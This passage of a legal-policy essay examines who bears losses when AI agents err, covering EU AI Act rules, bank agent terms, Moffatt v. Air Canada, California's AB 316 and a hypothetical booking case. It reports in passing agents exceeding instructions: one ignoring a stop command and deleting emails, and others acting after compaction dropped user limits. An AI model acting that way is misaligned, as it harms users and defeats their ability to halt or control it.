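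A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose. Swapping the model inside a recruitment system might therefore turn a deployer into a provider. If the developer swaps the model instead, the product maker must still ensure that the whole system complies. The Act requires the product maker to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. A careful product maker would use that agreement to demand notice of every model change.

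A different test applies to modified models. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. *Silent Updates* points out that a compute threshold mainly covers fine-tuning, or further training. A company can transform a product's behaviour with new instructions, filters or compaction rules without becoming the model's provider, because these changes use almost no training compute.

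The Act's high-risk rules assign responsibility fairly well according to control and knowledge. But an assistant that plans dinners and answers an occasional question about painkillers probably isn't a high-risk system, so the product maker would have no duty under those rules to test long conversations or keep logs. Even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't expressly require logs to contain the exact text the model received, which is the evidence an investigator would most need.

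The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) describes an amendment that postpones many of these duties. The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Model developers didn't get the same delay, and their basic duties began in August 2025. So developers already have to inform product makers about their models, while most product makers and deployers don't yet have to meet the high-risk rules.

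### Contracts that leave the loss with the customer

Companies can also try to settle responsibility in advance by contract. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (version of 18 March 2026) treats whatever an AI agent does with a customer's login as the customer's own act. The bank has no obligation to check whether the agent had authority. The customer must monitor the agent, and is responsible if it misinterprets an instruction, "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it".

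Suppose a customer tells her agent never to pay a bill above $500 without asking, and compaction removes the instruction from the agent's context. The agent then pays a mistaken bill for $5,000. Under her agreement with the bank, she bears the loss rather than the bank.

The bank has a fair argument, because it didn't build the agent and never received the $500 limit. If it had to refund every mistaken payment, it would be insuring other companies' software. But the bank does control access to the account. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October 2026 that it was blocking outside agents from logging in. A bank that recognised an agent and let it in anyway would have more control over the result and should probably bear more of the responsibility.

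Other banks have followed. Wells Fargo made customers responsible for their agents in terms that took effect on 24 November, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that several of the largest American banks tightened their terms within a short time while building their own AI assistants. A customer who wants to use an agent may soon have little choice of terms between banks, which would make it harder to argue that she freely accepted the risk.

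These terms have legal limits. Keverenge (2026) writes in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* that the bank's warning applies "subject to applicable consumer protections". JPMorgan's agreement preserves any legal duty to act in good faith and with reasonable care. Federal law also limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. But if a customer gave another person the means of access, the law generally doesn't protect her from that person's transfers until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. Whether an AI agent counts as such a person is unsettled. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

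The agreement applies only between the bank and its customer, so she can still claim against the company that sold her the agent. But that company probably has its own terms. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that AI providers often require arbitration, bar customers from suing as a group and cap what they will pay. If every company in the chain does this, the loss stays with the user, even though she had the least control over the summary. Contracts are a good way for a developer and a product maker to divide a loss, because both can negotiate, but they are much poorer evidence of what a consumer should bear.

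### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada tried a different argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case about wrong information from its chatbot, decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even after travelling. A page it linked to contradicted this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

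Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

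This view supports holding deployers responsible to the people they serve. Air Canada chose to put the chatbot on its site, and it knew its own refund policy. Moffatt could have followed the link, but had no reason to think the page was more reliable than the chatbot.

The decision is well known but narrow. It came from a small-claims tribunal, and because Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, Rivers had no occasion to divide the loss between the airline and any software supplier. He also didn't decide whether contract terms could have protected Air Canada, because the airline's defence relied on tariff terms that it never produced. A company with clear terms and a better-prepared case might do better, although it would still have trouble blaming the chatbot.

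### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has barred a similar argument by statute. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section, enacted by AB 316, has applied since 1 January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) analysis raises a worry similar to Matthias's, that courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame to systems that learn.

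Under AB 316, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies, so no one is automatically liable. In the $5,000 bill case, the product maker couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent decided to pay on its own. But it could argue that the developer's summary left out the limit, or that the customer should have set a limit at her bank.

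That is close to the principle of control and knowledge, since it removes the AI, the only party that can't pay or change its behavior, and leaves the others to argue about what each could have foreseen and prevented. But in the mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people who could no longer blame the AI often shifted some of that blame to the victim or the user. Judges in California may need to remind jurors not to assign the user the share of blame they would have given the AI.

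### The case for holding users responsible

Users sometimes deserve part of the responsibility. The argument runs:

1. The user decides whether to give an agent access to an inbox or a bank account, and gets the benefit of doing so.
2. The user may be the only person who knows an important fact, such as a prescription or a dispute with a client.
3. The user can often prevent a serious loss cheaply, by keeping a backup, using a card with a low limit or leaving the approval step on.
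4. If somebody else always paid, users would have less reason to take these precautions, and careful customers would pay for careless ones through higher prices.
5. So a user who knowingly skips a cheap precaution should bear part of the loss.

This view already fits California's general law. According to a California Legislature floor analysis of AB 316, people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on themselves. The view is most persuasive when applied to professionals. An accountant who has read that agents can lose instructions, and then gives one unlimited access to clients' money, has both knowledge and control.

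The case for holding users responsible is much weaker when they can't exercise control in practice. JPMorgan expects customers to monitor their agents, but an agent can make a payment in seconds, and a customer who had to watch every step would gain little from using an agent. A duty to monitor also makes sense only if the product has a working stop button. Summer Yue was watching her agent and told it to stop, but it kept deleting her emails.

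Approval steps have a similar weakness. In an invented example, an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 2,000 is harmful, so the user sees a harmful request about once every 50 days. A user who approves everything without reading will be right 1,999 times out of 2,000, which makes the habit easy to form. A product maker can foresee this and should save approvals for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo.

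Scalable Capital, a German bank, offers a better model. According to Hong, it let customers connect AI assistants in August 2026, but customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money. A customer who approves a bad trade has seen it and had a chance to refuse. By blocking payments and withdrawals, the bank also limited the worst outcome for customers who don't read carefully.

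A warning makes the user responsible only if it gives her information she can act on. "AI can make mistakes" wouldn't have helped the woman on warfarin, because it would have given her no reason to repeat one particular fact. A notice that the assistant could no longer use her first ten messages would have given her that reason.

### One booking, two sets of facts

In a hypothetical incident, a travel agency puts an AI booking agent on its website. A customer whose father is ill asks for refundable tickets only. After she and the agent have compared flights for an hour, the software running the agent condenses the conversation into a summary that omits this requirement. The agent then buys non-refundable tickets for $2,400. Six days later she has to cancel, and the airline refunds nothing.

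In the first version, the product maker's own harness writes the summaries. Two other travel agencies complained last month that the harness was losing customers' conditions, and the product maker neither fixed the fault nor warned anyone. The developer had told product makers that summaries can lose details. The travel agency tested long conversations before launch and found no problem, but it designed a confirmation page that shows the dates and price but nothing about refunds. The customer checked the page and approved the purchase.

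In the second version, the developer supplies encrypted summaries. The night before the booking, it replaced the model that writes them without changing the model's name or telling anyone. The product maker had run 300 long test conversations on the old version without losing a condition. It had also built a confirmation page that shows whether tickets are refundable, and had warned travel agencies not to remove it. This agency removed it because too many customers were abandoning their bookings. The agency told the customer in the first line of its email that the tickets were non-refundable and that she could cancel free of charge within 24 hours. She read the email that evening and did not cancel.

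| Party | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0% | 30% ($720) |
| Product maker | 75% ($1,800) | 10% ($240) |
| Travel agency | 25% ($600) | 40% ($960) |
| Customer | 0% | 20% ($480) |

These percentages are judgements, and a court could reasonably choose others. In the first version, the product maker knew about the fault and could have fixed it. The travel agency deserves a smaller share because it left refunds off a page meant to catch mistakes. The customer gave a clear instruction and checked everything she was shown.

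In the second version, the travel agency bears the most responsibility because it removed a safeguard after a specific warning. The developer made the change that lost the condition, and only the developer could have announced that change. The product maker tested carefully but chose summaries it couldn't read, so it bears a small share. The customer knew what she had asked for and had a day to fix the problem for free. Her share would have been zero if the notice had been at the bottom of a long email, or if she had spent that day at her father's bedside and hadn't opened the email.

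She would probably claim first from the travel agency, the only company she dealt with. In the second version, the agency would owe her $1,920 and could try to recover $960 from the other two companies. If the developer's terms capped its liability at $100, the agency could end up paying the remaining $620 of the developer's share. The agency would also need the developer's records to prove that the model had changed that night, because the model's name on the agency's account would have stayed the same.
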